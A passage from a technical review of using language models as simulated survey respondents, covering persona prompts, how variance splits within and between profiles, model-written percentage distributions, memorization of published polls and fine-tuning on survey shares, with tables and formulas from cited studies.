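where $s_X$ is the standard deviation of the attribute, $n$ is the sample size and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of answers among people with the same attributes. Removing disagreement within profiles lowers $\sigma$ but leaves the average answer of each profile, and therefore $b$, unchanged. A researcher would get the right coefficient with false precision. If the coefficients themselves are wrong, the model has also misjudged how profiles differ from each other, and adding random variation to its answers can't repair that.

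The same two errors appear in the criticism of simulated minorities. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) compared four models with 3,200 human participants from 16 demographic groups. They conclude that models both misportray groups, by getting wrong what members typically think, and flatten them, by losing the variety within each group. They add that a prompt built on an identity can treat that identity as if it fixed a person's views. People who survey a minority often want to know how its members differ from each other, and a flattened sample is least useful for that.

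Newer models have not removed the gap with human samples. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) compares a quick and a slow way of producing silicon samples with GPT-5.4. The quick method did at least as well, but both methods produced samples that diverged meaningfully from the human ones.

### What the variance consists of

Suchecki and Florès offer the most detailed account of how persona prompts change the spread. They put the same 14,000 profiles, 500 from each of 28 countries, to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as well as to GPT-5-mini, with one question per call. Their regression on the 31 attributes divides the variance as follows, averaged over the 15 questions and with total human variance set to 1:

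| | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained by the persona | 0.192 | 0.617 | 0.468 |
| Not explained by the persona | 0.808 | 0.255 | 0.147 |
| Total variance | 1 | 0.872 | 0.615 |

Gemini's total variance is close to the human total, but most of it lies between profiles, while most human variance lies within them. The persona explains about three times as much variance in Gemini's answers as in people's. A researcher who compared only the totals would miss this difference.

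Even the near-human total is partly an accident of averaging. Gemini's answers varied more than people's on six questions and less on nine:

| Question | People, explained by persona | Gemini, explained by persona | Gemini, total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can most people be trusted? | 0.17 | 1.21 | 1.83 |
| Should children learn obedience? | 0.23 | 1.22 | 1.57 |
| How satisfied are you with life? | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
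| How worried are you about climate change? | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| How interested are you in politics? | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.23 |

Only four of Gemini's 15 totals fell within 15 percent of the human figure. On political interest, 79.7 percent of its personas and 88.6 percent of GPT-5-mini's were "quite interested", compared with 33.2 percent of people. On trust, Gemini's variance was nearly twice the human figure, yet 43 percent of its answers fell on a single point of the 11-point scale, while people's most common answer made up 19 percent of theirs. Gemini's answers clustered on a few widely separated values, which shows that variance can be too high even when a model uses too few of the options.

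The missing variance within profiles also makes a silicon sample look more precise than it is. The standard error is proportional to the square root of the unexplained variance, so reducing that variance from 0.808 to 0.147 shrinks the standard error to 43 percent of its proper size. A regression on 1,000 GPT-5-mini personas would appear about as precise as one on 5,500 people.

### What a correlation with real people can show

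Because each persona describes a real respondent, Suchecki and Florès could compare every simulated answer with that person's own. The correlation was 0.28 for Gemini and 0.26 for GPT-5-mini. They treat these low values as a failure to reproduce the individual's answers, which is fair if the simulated respondent is meant to represent that person. A silicon sample has a different aim, and the right benchmark for it is lower than readers might expect.

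Suppose a perfect method replaced each respondent with another real person of the same profile. If $Y$ and $Y'$ are the answers of two such people, all they have in common is the profile's average, so

$$\mathrm{Corr}(Y, Y') = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathrm{E}(Y \mid P)\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)} = 0.192$$

| Source of the answer | Average correlation with the matched person |
|---|---|
| Another person with the same profile | 0.19 |
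| GPT-5-mini | 0.26 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.28 |
| Regression fitted to human answers | 0.44 |

The value in the first row assumes that the regression captures everything the attributes reveal. Both models did better than this perfect sample would because they tend to answer close to what is typical for a profile, which is a safer guess than the answer of another person with that profile. The regression's predictions are safer still. A correlation above 0.19 therefore suggests that a model's answers vary too little to be realistic.

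Suchecki and Florès tested this by comparing each answer with the regression's estimate of the average human answer for that profile. The correlation with this average was 0.59 for Gemini's answers, 0.55 for GPT-5-mini's and 0.44 for people's own. Both models also favoured particular positions, and their average answers differed from the human ones by about half a standard deviation. After correction for this shift, Gemini's answer was closer to the profile's average than the real person's answer in 57 percent of cases, and GPT-5-mini's was closer in 62 percent.

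Around half of the variance that personas added, though, distinguishes profiles in ways that the regression did not find among people. Multiplying a model's variance on a question by its squared correlation with the human average for each profile gives the part that follows the human pattern. Over the 15 questions, this part comes to about 0.32 for Gemini and 0.20 for GPT-5-mini. Subtracting it from the variance that the persona explains leaves about 0.30 for Gemini and 0.27 for GPT-5-mini.

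These differences come partly from the weight that the models put on particular attributes. The persona's view on equal treatment accounted for 67 percent of the predictable variance in GPT-5-mini's answers on whether government should reduce income differences. Among people, it accounted for 14 percent, and country mattered most. Across all 15 questions, the 21 personal values in the profile accounted for 70 percent of GPT-5-mini's predictable variance and 37 percent of people's. The models gave the most weight to whichever attribute was closest in meaning to the question. The prompt always listed the values immediately before the question, so their position may explain part of the effect.

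### Repeated calls and missing attributes

If the model drew its answers from a realistic distribution for each profile, its answers to repeated questions would vary about as much as those of different people with the same profile. Suchecki and Florès put the 15 questions to 1,000 GPT-5-mini personas three times each. In 58 percent of cases, all three answers were identical. The variance between repeated answers averaged 0.098, or 12 percent of the 0.808 that profiles leave unexplained among people. This percentage ranged from 4.5 for life satisfaction to 31.5 for loyalty towards leaders.

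They did not repeat the test with Gemini, but they ran it at temperature 0, so it would presumably have returned nearly the same answer each time. If so, most of Gemini's unexplained 0.255 reflects persona details that affect the answer in ways the regression misses, and again not disagreement among people with the same profile.

Removing information from the persona is a more revealing test. For each question, Suchecki and Florès withheld the three attributes that best predicted GPT-5-mini's answers. In one version they deleted the attributes' lines, and in another they replaced only the values with "not recorded". The middle row below is the total minus the explained part.

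| GPT-5-mini, 1,000 personas | Full persona | Three lines deleted | Three marked "not recorded" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained by the persona | 0.427 | 0.230 | 0.219 |
| Not explained | 0.186 | 0.198 | 0.201 |
| Total variance | 0.613 | 0.428 | 0.420 |

Leaving attributes out of a profile doesn't change how much survey respondents disagree, but the researcher can explain less of the disagreement, so variance moves from explained to unexplained. A model that sampled from the people who fit the shorter description would show the same shift. With shorter profiles, GPT-5-mini lost about 0.2 of explained variance but gained only about 0.01 of unexplained variance, so its total variance fell. Its answers became more uniform, and the share of its most common answer rose from 45 to 55 percent.

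The remaining attributes explained some of the variance that the removed ones had explained. In an earlier run that removed only the strongest attribute, the second strongest became the best predictor for 13 of the 15 questions. However, individual questions differed widely from the average. Removing the three attributes eliminated about 90 percent of the explained variance for loyalty towards leaders and for life satisfaction, but increased it for political interest and for both questions on immigration.

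The experiments cover only two small, fast models, and those on repeated calls and missing attributes used only GPT-5-mini. All prompts were in English and called the persona "a consumer". They also listed the answer options in one fixed order, so a preference for a position in the list could explain some of the concentration on single answers. Florès founded a company that sells synthetic samples, so the result does not obviously serve a commercial interest.

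### How much of the human residual is error

A sceptic can object that much of the missing 0.808 isn't worth recovering, because it includes hasty and careless answers. Suchecki and Florès had no repeated answers from the same people, so their reliability test had to assume values for $\rho$, the share of the variance in human answers that isn't error. The corrected share that the persona explains is

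$$R^2_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{R^2}{\rho}$$

If people's answers have a reliability of 0.7, the human figure rises from 0.19 to 0.27, and if the reliability is 0.5, it rises to 0.38. The figure for GPT-5-mini is 0.88 after correcting for variation between its repeated answers. Error alone would explain the gap on a typical question only if human reliability were about 0.22, which would mean that more than three quarters of the variance in people's answers was noise.

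The same assumptions give a rough estimate of the stable disagreement missing from the model's answers. At a reliability of 0.7, error makes up 0.30 of human variance and the persona explains 0.19, which leaves 0.51 for lasting differences among people with the same profile. A reliability of 0.5 leaves 0.31. For GPT-5-mini, the persona explains 0.468 of the total variance of 0.615 and repeated calls account for 0.098, so at most about 0.05 remains. Allowing for error in the human answers therefore makes the shortfall considerably smaller, but most of it remains.

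It also applies only when a researcher wants to know what people really think and doesn't need the error from careless answers. A silicon sample used to plan the size of a human survey, or to test a method of analysis, needs to include that error because the real data will contain it.

### When a persona improves the answers

Fröhling and colleagues describe the results on persona prompts as mixed, and suggest that how much people's answers to a question vary may explain why. If nearly everyone agrees, a persona can only move the model away from the majority's answer, because its default is already close to it. On a divisive question, the model needs information about the person to depart from its default. The researchers therefore expect personas to help most where people disagree. They designed a test using four surveys from the United States and Germany, six models and 20 questions per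 survey.

Fröhling and colleagues note that earlier work suggests the opposite. In studies where people label texts, for example as offensive or not, persona prompts worked better when the labellers largely agreed. The two views may be compatible, because the amount of disagreement matters less than whether it follows the attributes in the persona. When people split 50/50 on a question, a persona that states gender predicts every answer if all men say yes and all women say no, but no persona helps if every profile is itself split 50/50. Consistent with this account, Hu and Collier (2024), cited by Fröhling and colleagues, found that the attributes most strongly correlated with people's answers also made the best personas, but that attributes usually explained less than 10 percent of the variance in labelling tasks.

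Persona prompts can make simulated group averages much more accurate when they specify an attribute that people rarely share with the model's default audience, such as nationality. In a study by C. Wang (2026) on the same European survey, described by Suchecki and Florès, adding the country to the prompt raised the typical correlation between simulated and real country averages from −0.03 to 0.52, but the simulated answers still barely matched those of individuals.

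Persona prompts may not help when the respondents come from a single country. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues, 2026) compared model answers with and without a persona on 31 World Values Survey questions. The personas used up to eight attributes of real US respondents, which gave more than 70,000 respondent-question pairs. Personas brought no clear overall improvement and often made the match with real answers significantly worse. Most questions hardly changed, and most of the decline was in a few questions and some underrepresented groups.

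These results come from Llama-2-13B and Qwen3-4B, both small open models, with one answer per prompt at a temperature of 0.3. Scores based on matching individuals also penalise realistic disagreement. If 70 percent of the people in every profile agree with a statement, a model that always answers "agree" matches 70 percent of them, while a model whose answers have the same 70/30 split matches 58 percent on average. A persona prompt could therefore score worse just because it restored some spread. This is less likely to explain the damage to particular groups, because Taday Morocho and colleagues used measures that also give credit for near misses.

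### Richer profiles

More detailed personas could in principle make up for the missing disagreement. As a profile gains detail, fewer people fit it, and more of the variance in human opinion lies between profiles rather than within them. If the profiles were complete, people who fit the same one would differ only by momentary error. A model that always gave one answer per persona would then produce nearly the right spread, provided it drew the right conclusion from every detail.

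Digital twins are simulated respondents built from extensive data on one person. Suchecki and Florès summarise the largest trial, *Digital twins are funhouse mirrors* by Peng, Brucks and colleagues (2026). The researchers gave models each person's answers to more than 500 questions and compared the twins with their human counterparts in 19 preregistered studies. The average correlation between a twin's answers and the matched person's was about 0.20, and the twins' answers varied less than people's. Accuracy was 0.748 with the full profile and 0.746 with demographics only, a difference that was not statistically significant.

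A correlation of 0.20 would be unremarkable for an ordinary silicon sample with a short profile, but it is poor for a twin, which is built from far more data. Richer profiles did improve the match in how people differ from each other, but they did not recover people's exact answers. A smaller analysis by Florès of twins built from the same kind of data found an accuracy of 0.765 with demographics and 0.757 with 500 previous answers. Its sample was too small to rule out an improvement in correlation.

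Interviews have given better results. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024, a different Park from the study of uniform answers) built simulated respondents from two-hour interviews with 1,052 people. Suchecki and Florès report that these simulated respondents predicted the people's answers to the General Social Survey more accurately than personas with only demographics did. According to Fröhling and colleagues, the same group later found that detailed survey answers worked about as well as interviews, but that accuracy dropped significantly when the simulations used only age, gender, race and political ideology.

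The results for Peng and colleagues' twins and for the interview-based respondents seem to conflict on the value of detail, but the tasks differed. A long interview about someone's life, or a large set of survey answers, may touch on many of the subjects in a general social survey. The twins were tested on nineteen separate studies, which are less likely to ask about things the profile already covers. Other evidence also suggests that relevance matters more than length. Fröhling and colleagues cite an experiment by Hwang and colleagues (2023) in which the three past opinions closest in meaning to the question worked as well as demographics, ideology and 16 randomly chosen opinions combined. They also cite a study in which irrelevant details, such as a name or favourite colour, lowered performance on tasks with correct answers by up to 30 percentage points.

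Adding a person's relevant opinions to a persona prompt may improve predictions without correcting the spread of answers. GPT-5-mini's answers already depended too heavily on the attribute closest to the question, and a past opinion on the same subject is even closer. If the model's answers almost always follow that opinion and people's follow it only loosely, the simulated groups will be too far apart and too uniform internally. Accuracy doesn't measure this, so a test of detailed profiles also has to compare how much variance the profile explains in the model's answers and in people's.

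The extra detail also has to come from real people. Taday Morocho and colleagues cite work on personas written by a language model. As the model supplied more of the attributes, the simulated populations drifted further from real outcomes, including election results.

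## Asking the model to state the percentages

A researcher who needs only a group's totals doesn't have to simulate its members. They can ask the model once how the whole group would divide, and the model writes a verbalized distribution, such as 40 percent A, 30 percent B, 20 percent C and 10 percent D. If they also need individual answers, software can draw them at random with those probabilities. A thousand draws will divide close to 40/30/20/10 because the randomness comes from outside the model, but they will be only as accurate as the model's percentages.

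### One model, three different distributions

Meister and colleagues posed the problem. Their biased-coin test had shown that a model's written percentages can be nearly right while the probabilities it assigns to the answer options are far off. They then ran the same comparison on surveys, using 100 contentious questions from OpinionQA with six US groups, 100 questions from GlobalOpinionQA with 26 countries, and a new dataset about books. For the last, 346 people each said how likely they were to read 26 books, out of 235 that The New York Times had judged the best of the past two decades.

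Each model's distribution came from three sources: its option probabilities, percentages it wrote, and a sequence of 30 answers in a single reply. The model generates each answer in the sequence with the earlier ones in its context, so it can balance them, which it can't do across separate calls. The table gives the average total variation distance between the models' distributions and those of the human groups.

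| | Written percentages | Sequence of 30 answers | Option probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | – |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
| Anthropic Haiku | 0.254 | 0.309 | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |

Guessing the same percentage for every option scores 0.363. Every model beat that score with its written percentages, but none did with its option probabilities. GPT-4 had the worst option probabilities of the three models measured and the best written percentages.

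These distances are averaged over two kinds of prompt, one that only names the group and one that also shows the model the group's real answer distributions on five other questions, the most similar ones where possible. Adding these distributions improved the results of every model except GPT-3.5, so errors without survey data are likely to be somewhat larger than the table shows. It also reduced stereotyping. When the prompt only named Democrats, the models estimated that 13 percent of them were "very unlikely" to read a given book and 25 percent "very likely", while the real figures were 33 and 12 percent.

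Meister and colleagues also had crowd workers guess the groups' answers on OpinionQA and the books. The workers' average distance was 0.250, compared with 0.204 for GPT-4's written percentages on the same questions. The researchers call the workers' guesses a weak standard, because people are known to misjudge the views of the opposing party, and nobody would accept a survey that asked participants to guess what others think.

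Asking eight randomly chosen members of each group would have been about as accurate as asking GPT-4, whose error was 0.229. A random sample of 30 from the true distribution misses it by 0.115 on average. This error is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so it reaches 0.229 at about $30 \times (0.115/0.229)^2 \approx 8$ draws.

### Written percentages against pooled answers

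Option probabilities are a weak baseline for written percentages, because most silicon samples pool the answers of many personas instead. Jang and colleagues compared written percentages with that method on 100 Pew questions. With one call per question and no persona, gpt-4o's percentages were an average distance of 0.22 from Pew's results. The pooled answers of 100 personas took 100 calls per question and were a distance of 0.46 from Pew's results.

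To test whether a poor choice of personas explained the gap, Jang and colleagues built a second set from the people who had answered each question, drawn with Pew's survey weights. The distance was 0.484, no better than before. Written percentages also gave smaller distances than personas in each of three open models, on 24 questions with two to four options. Where the two methods were closest, the distances were 0.184 for written percentages and 0.254 for personas. Where they were furthest apart, the distances were 0.202 and 0.362.

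Even on the 25 questions where the written percentages did worst, they were closer to the public's answers than the pooled personas were, with a distance of 0.339 against 0.494. The researchers examined these questions to see whether pooling is safer when the model's estimate of public opinion is wrong. The result is strong evidence for written percentages, because choosing questions by one method's error puts that method at a disadvantage. A distance of 0.339 is still poor, since an even guess did about as well on Meister and colleagues' questions.

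Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026) examined the spread more closely in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, using 84 policy questions from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, a survey of about 60,000 US adults. They divided the respondents into 20 groups by ideology, gender and race. For each of the 1,680 combinations of question and group, GPT-4o-mini either answered 20 times as a member of the group or stated what percentage of the group would choose each answer.

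In 77 percent of the combinations, the written percentages were closer to the human distribution than the 20 repeated answers were. The standard deviation of the repeated answers averaged 0.423 below the human one, mostly because all 20 were often identical. The standard deviation of the written percentages averaged 0.042 above the human one. These differences appear to be measured in steps on the answer scale. When a group was nearly unanimous, the written percentages overstated the minority's share, and 20 identical answers could be closer to the human distribution.

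Errors in the written percentages were also easier to predict. A regression that used only the question's text, the group and the form of the prompt explained about half the variation in overall error on questions it had not been fitted to. For repeated answers, such a regression did worse than assuming the average error every time. A pollster could use these predictions to decide which questions to put to real people, but would first need human answers to similar questions to fit the regression.

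Both studies asked about groups, but a model can also write percentages for one described person. In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) had ten open models do this. They compared eight ways of getting survey answers, using real respondents' profiles from four surveys, and averaged each method's results over everyone in a subgroup, such as women or people from one state. Written percentages matched the subgroups well on all four surveys, and letting the model reason first did not consistently help.

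This version gives each persona its own spread, the part of human variance that ordinary persona prompts mostly lose. But a correct subgroup average doesn't prove that each persona's spread is right. If half of a subgroup's members are certain to vote for a party and half are certain not to, a model that writes 50/50 for every member matches the subgroup average even though it is wrong about each person.

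### Why a request for a distribution might work

Zhang and colleagues turned the same idea into a general prompting method, verbalized sampling. The model writes several responses, usually five, and gives each a numerical probability, so the method also works for tasks with no list of options, such as writing jokes, stories and lines of dialogue.

Their explanation builds on typicality bias, which sharpens a model until it gives the most typical reply to each prompt. If a user asks for one joke about coffee, the model gives the most typical joke, and if the user asks for five, it gives a typical list that doesn't show that some jokes are more common than others. If the user asks for jokes with their probabilities, the most typical reply is itself a distribution. That distribution can approximate what the base model learned, so collapsing onto a single reply does little harm.

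Verbalized sampling asks a model for several responses and the probability of each. One test used Tulu 3, a family of models whose developers published a version from each training stage. When continuing poems, the base model had a diversity score of 45.4 percent. After supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization (DPO), the model scored 10.8 percent with an ordinary prompt and about 30 percent with verbalized sampling, or two thirds of the base model's score. In another test, Claude 4 Sonnet listed US states with a probability for each. Averaged over ten trials, these probabilities were close to the states' relative frequencies in RedPajama, a public collection of pretraining text, with a KL divergence of 0.12.

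The comparison with RedPajama also shows the limits of the theory for survey research. The theory predicts that the written probabilities will follow the training text, where the shares of opinion can differ from those in a population. The text also contains reports of polls, and a model that draws on them could match the population better than the theory predicts. The state test can't show whether a model draws on people's opinions or on poll reports, because nobody polls the public on which state to name.

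One experiment did use human behaviour as the target. Models played the person being persuaded in 200 recorded conversations where one person had tried to get another to donate to Save the Children. Verbalized sampling produced a distribution of donations closer to the real one than ordinary prompts did. GPT-4.1 did about as well as a smaller model that Zhang and colleagues had fine-tuned on such conversations.

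The method also lets the user control diversity by asking for responses with probabilities below a threshold, such as 0.10. A lower threshold gives more varied responses, which is useful for writing stories. In a survey, this control would have the same weakness as temperature, because the user sets the spread without evidence of how much people disagree.

Asking for probabilities may not be what makes the replies varied, either. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with a plain request for all possible answers to simple questions. With up to 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8 percent of the valid ones after the plain request and 87.2 percent when the same prompt also asked for probabilities. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 92.4 and 93.8 percent. A survey question already lists the options, so the model only has to supply the probabilities.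 On such questions, Jang and colleagues found no significant difference between verbalized sampling and their own request for percentages.

### Too flat, and often with a different top answer

The percentages a model writes out are usually closer to human answers than the probabilities it assigns to the answer options. Liu and colleagues studied the source of this improvement using World Values Survey questions, with the country named in the prompt. Alignment is the score from 0 to 1 based on the Wasserstein distance. The last two rows show how close each distribution's top answer is to the most common human answer, also on a scale from 0 to 1.

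| | Llama-3.1-70B | OLMo-3.1-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment, option probabilities | 0.804 | 0.779 | 0.765 |
| Alignment, written percentages | 0.865 | 0.843 | 0.875 |
| Top answer, option probabilities | 0.813 | 0.748 | 0.799 |
| Top answer, written percentages | 0.791 | 0.765 | 0.809 |

Asking the models for percentages clearly brought the shape of their answer distributions closer to people's, but they were about as likely as before to get the most common answer wrong.

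The percentages these models write also divide opinion more evenly than people do, as their entropies showed earlier. Gong and colleagues found a slightly higher standard deviation than in human answers, which suggests the same thing.

Hedging could explain this pattern, as it could explain the flat answers of base models. A forecaster who can't tell whether the public splits 60/20/10/10 or 20/60/10/10 might reasonably write 40/40/10/10, which raises the normalized entropy from 0.79 to 0.86. The written percentages don't show whether the extra spread comes from a divided public or an uncertain forecaster.

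The percentages a model writes also often disagree with the answer it gives when asked for just one. When the prompt named the country, the option with the highest written percentage differed from the model's most likely single answer on 37 percent of questions, averaged over the three models. This is more surprising because the single-answer prompt asked the model to respond as "a typical respondent" from that country. The typical respondent gives the most common answer, so a consistent model would choose the option to which it assigns the highest percentage. The "typical respondent" wording also explains some of the concentration in the option probabilities, since a typical respondent has only one answer.

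Some of these mismatches will be near-ties. If a model writes 31% for one option and 30% for another, and its own answer is the second, that counts as a disagreement. Others may come from reading the model's own answer off the first token, since that answer depends partly on how researchers read it. Ahnert and colleagues changed the labels and order of the options and measured whether models still gave the same answer, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Models with 32 to 70 billion parameters scored 0.27 when the researchers read the first token, 0.60 when the models wrote percentages, and 0.74 when they had to write out one valid option.

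### Mixing the two distributions

Liu and colleagues propose a compromise that keeps most of the written shape but puts the model's own answer on top. It is a weighted average of the two distributions:

$$D = w\,D_{\text{option}} + (1-w)\,D_{\text{written}}, \qquad 0 \le w \le 1$$

Suppose the option probabilities are 97/2/1/0 and the written percentages are 30/40/20/10. If the mixture gives weight $w$ to the option probabilities, option A overtakes B when $w$ passes 0.095. At $w = 0.1$ the mixture is 36.7/36.2/18.1/9.0, which ranks the model's most probable answer first and stays close to the written percentages.

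To choose $w$, they minimise a loss with two parts:

$$L = TV(D, D_{\text{written}}) + \lambda\,\max\Big(0,\ \max_{k \ne t} D_k - D_t\Big)$$

Here $t$ is the model's own top answer. The first part penalises any move away from the written percentages. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, applies only when another option is ahead of $t$. All the questions in a dataset share one value of $w$, so many of them get more of the option probabilities than they need.

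The table shows averages over six models and three datasets.

| | Written percentages | Mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Same top answer as the model's own (percent) | 71.6 | 95.6 |
| Total variation distance from people | 0.288 | 0.338 |
| Normalized entropy (people: 0.75) | 0.85 | 0.73 |

The mixture's top answer is nearly always the model's own, and its average spread almost exactly matches that of human answers. Yet it is further from people's answers than the written percentages are. Averaging a distribution that is too flat with one that is too peaked gives an intermediate spread, but the added peak is often on the wrong option. In the example above, the mixture would reduce the distance from 0.10 to 0.06 if people divided 40/30/20/10, but increase it from 0 to 0.07 if they divided 30/40/20/10.

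Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on the purpose. Liu and colleagues subtract the distance from the consistency rate and call the result net utility, which rises from 0.43 to 0.62. This weights consistency and distance equally. They also used human answers to choose $\lambda$, although the average $\lambda$ across the six models worked nearly as well for each model. If a model's top answer depends partly on the order of the options, the mixture carries that bias into the percentages.

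### A forecast of people or a record of the model

When a model states percentages, it is estimating how other people would answer. A political analyst can correctly expect a party to win 40 percent of the vote without being 40 percent likely to vote for it. Someone who wants to forecast a survey may need only these estimates. The model's own opinions don't matter for that purpose, and mixing them in would only add error.

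An auditor who wants to know which opinions a chatbot passes on to its users needs to look at the answers it gives, not the percentages it states. If a model says the public is split 55/45 but takes the same side every time a user asks for its view, users get only that side. Liu and colleagues point out that a model can score well in an evaluation of its percentages even if it never gives the top answer itself. The percentages show that the training text contained information about both sides, but the model's answers may not reflect it.

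Meister and colleagues advise people who simulate survey answers to have the model write percentages, then use a separate random generator to draw individual answers from them. The simulated sample then has the spread the model wrote, but the model has not produced the answers as a respondent would. Percentages also don't allow follow-up questions. Gong and colleagues note that when the model answers as an individual, researchers can ask for reasons, for example, or show the simulated person a political message and ask again.

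A forecaster can also correct the predictions with a small human survey. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) argues that model outputs may contain enough information to be useful after such a correction, even though their spread can be too narrow. The simplest version is what statisticians call a difference estimator:

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(Y_j - f_j)$$

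The first term averages the predictions $f_i$ over a large number $N$ of profiles. The second corrects for the average error of the predictions for the $n$ people who answered. If the model overestimates support by ten points everywhere, the second term subtracts them. If the human sample is random, the estimate is right on average, however bad the predictions are.

Better predictions make the estimate more precise, but weak ones add little. If the researcher scales the predictions optimally and has them for a very large number of profiles, the variance of the estimate falls by a fraction equal to the square of the correlation between predictions and answers. In Suchecki and Florès's data, Gemini's persona answers correlated at 0.28 with those of the matched people. That would cut the variance by 8 percent, the same as adding about 85 people to a survey of 1,000.

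### Whether models remember published polls

The Pew results used in OpinionQA were all public before OpenAI released gpt-4o, so when the model gives an accurate percentage for one of these questions, it may be recalling a published table. Recall is fine for someone who wants the old result, but it doesn't help with a new question, and it misleads if opinion has changed since the survey.

Gong and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o-mini's training data may have included results from the survey they used, which came out in March 2023, seven months before that data ended. They think it unlikely that the data included results for the specific groups they studied, such as conservative non-white women. The model could still have combined a national total from its training data with general information about how conservatives differ from the country as a whole.

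The book ratings are a better check on whether the models repeated published results, because Meister and colleagues collected them for their study and the models could hardly have seen them. GPT-4's average distance was 0.229 over all three datasets and 0.204 over OpinionQA and the books. If the datasets count equally, its distance on GlobalOpinionQA was about 0.28. So GPT-4 was least accurate on these international polls, which is hard to explain if it mainly repeated published tables, since the poll results had long been public. The comparison is rough because the researchers had picked international questions with large differences between countries.

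*Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) checks for memorization using a survey released in February 2024. Training data for GPT-4o-mini ended before that date, and training data for Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 2.5 Flash ended after it. The study also removes or alters the information in the prompt. Its argument is that a model that had memorized the survey would give nearly exact figures for each country. The absence of such figures is weaker evidence against memorization than their presence would be for it, because a model may have memorized the ranking of countries, or an earlier survey on the same subject, without the exact numbers.

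Ahnert and colleagues come closest to a test on a later survey, because they included votes in the 2025 German federal election. The Llama and OLMo models came out before the fieldwork and the Qwen models shortly after it, so their training data is unlikely to include the survey results. The table shows how much each method changed the total variation distance from subgroups of voters, compared with reading first-token probabilities. A negative number means a closer match.

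| | US, 2016 | Germany, 2017 | Germany, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chosen option per person | +0.045 | −0.165 | −0.287 |
| Written percentages per person | −0.028 | −0.219 | −0.296 |

Written percentages still did far better than first-token probabilities on the 2025 election. For the regression's baseline model and answer format, the estimated distance for written percentages was 0.26 in 2017 and 0.28 in 2025, so accuracy fell only slightly on the election that the models had probably not seen. But their advantage over choosing one option per person shrank from 0.054 to 0.009. The advantage might have shrunk because memory of published results had helped the written percentages in 2017, but it could equally have shrunk because of changes in the parties or in how well the profiles predict votes.

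The test was also made easier because each profile described a real participant in the 2025 survey, so the models were given the mix of voters and had only to infer votes from the profiles. A model asked for a whole population's percentages on a new question isn't given that mix, and Jang and colleagues warn that the accuracy of its answer can't be checked in advance for a population without survey data. Pew's February 2026 question on the impact of artificial intelligence would allow a stricter test. If a model's training data ended before then, it can't include the results, although it may include earlier polls on the same subject.

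## Training models on survey distributions

Sampling, persona prompts and requests for percentages all leave the model's weights unchanged. Someone with survey results can instead train the model on them, so that the probability it gives each answer matches the share of a group that chose it. This works well on questions and groups that appear in the training data. Its value for research depends on how much of the improvement carries over to questions that nobody has asked yet.

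### Fitting shares instead of one answer

Suppose 60 percent of a group answers A, 40 percent answers B, and a model gives A the probability $q$. If training treats the majority answer as correct, the loss is $-\ln q$. It keeps falling until $q$ reaches 1, so the model ends at 100/0. If the target is the group's shares, the loss is the cross-entropy

$$L(q) = -0.6\ln q - 0.4\ln(1-q)$$

If 60% of survey respondents choose A and 40% choose B, the cross-entropy loss for a model that gives A probability $q$ is $-0.6\ln q - 0.4\ln(1-q)$. Its derivative, $-0.6/q + 0.4/(1-q)$, is zero at $q = 0.6$, so the loss is lowest when the model matches the survey. Training on individual answers gives the same result, because the average loss over 60 people who answered A and 40 who answered B is the same expression.

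| Model's split | Loss, majority answer as target | Loss, shares as target |
|---|---|---|
| 60/40 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 90/10 | 0.11 | 0.98 |
| 99/1 | 0.01 | 1.85 |

Some researchers instead minimise the KL divergence of the model's answers from the human shares. When those shares are the target, KL differs from cross-entropy only by a constant, so the two losses have identical gradients. In *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (2025), Cao, Liu and colleagues trained models on World Values Survey results and found that KL worked clearly better than cross-entropy. The difference must come from something else, such as a single-answer target for the cross-entropy version or chance variation between runs.

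Training on individual answers carries an extra risk of overfitting. If a detailed profile appears only once in the data, a model trained on it repeatedly can lower its loss by memorising that person's answer, which brings back the 100/0 prediction. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) make only one pass through their data, because cross-entropy gives well-calibrated probabilities as long as the model has not overfitted.

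In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) compared these targets directly. Their dataset, SubPOP, has 3,229 training questions from Pew's American Trends Panel, with the share of each of 22 US groups that chose each answer. The groups are defined by traits such as party, religion and income. They tested the trained models on about 500 OpinionQA questions, which come from other surveys of the same panel, and on 133 questions from the General Social Survey (GSS), which a different organisation runs. The table gives the average Wasserstein distance between the groups' answers and those of Llama-2-7B, a base model.

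| | OpinionQA | GSS |
|---|---|---|
| Even guess | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| No training | 0.173 | 0.206 |
| Trained on the majority answer | 0.163 | 0.178 |
| Trained on 100 single answers in proportion | 0.107 | 0.123 |
| Trained on the shares | 0.106 | 0.121 |
| Resampled human respondents | 0.031 | 0.033 |

As the algebra predicts, training on single answers sampled in proportion to the survey shares worked almost exactly as well as training on the shares themselves. Training on the majority answer brought little improvement, although it used the same questions and groups. Suh and colleagues also tested Modular Pluralism, a method that combines models trained on the texts of different communities. On OpinionQA it cut the error in predicting a group's top answer from 72.7 to 55.6 percent, but the distance between its predicted shares and the group's actual shares was 0.285, much worse than giving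 every answer an equal share.

### New respondents, same questions

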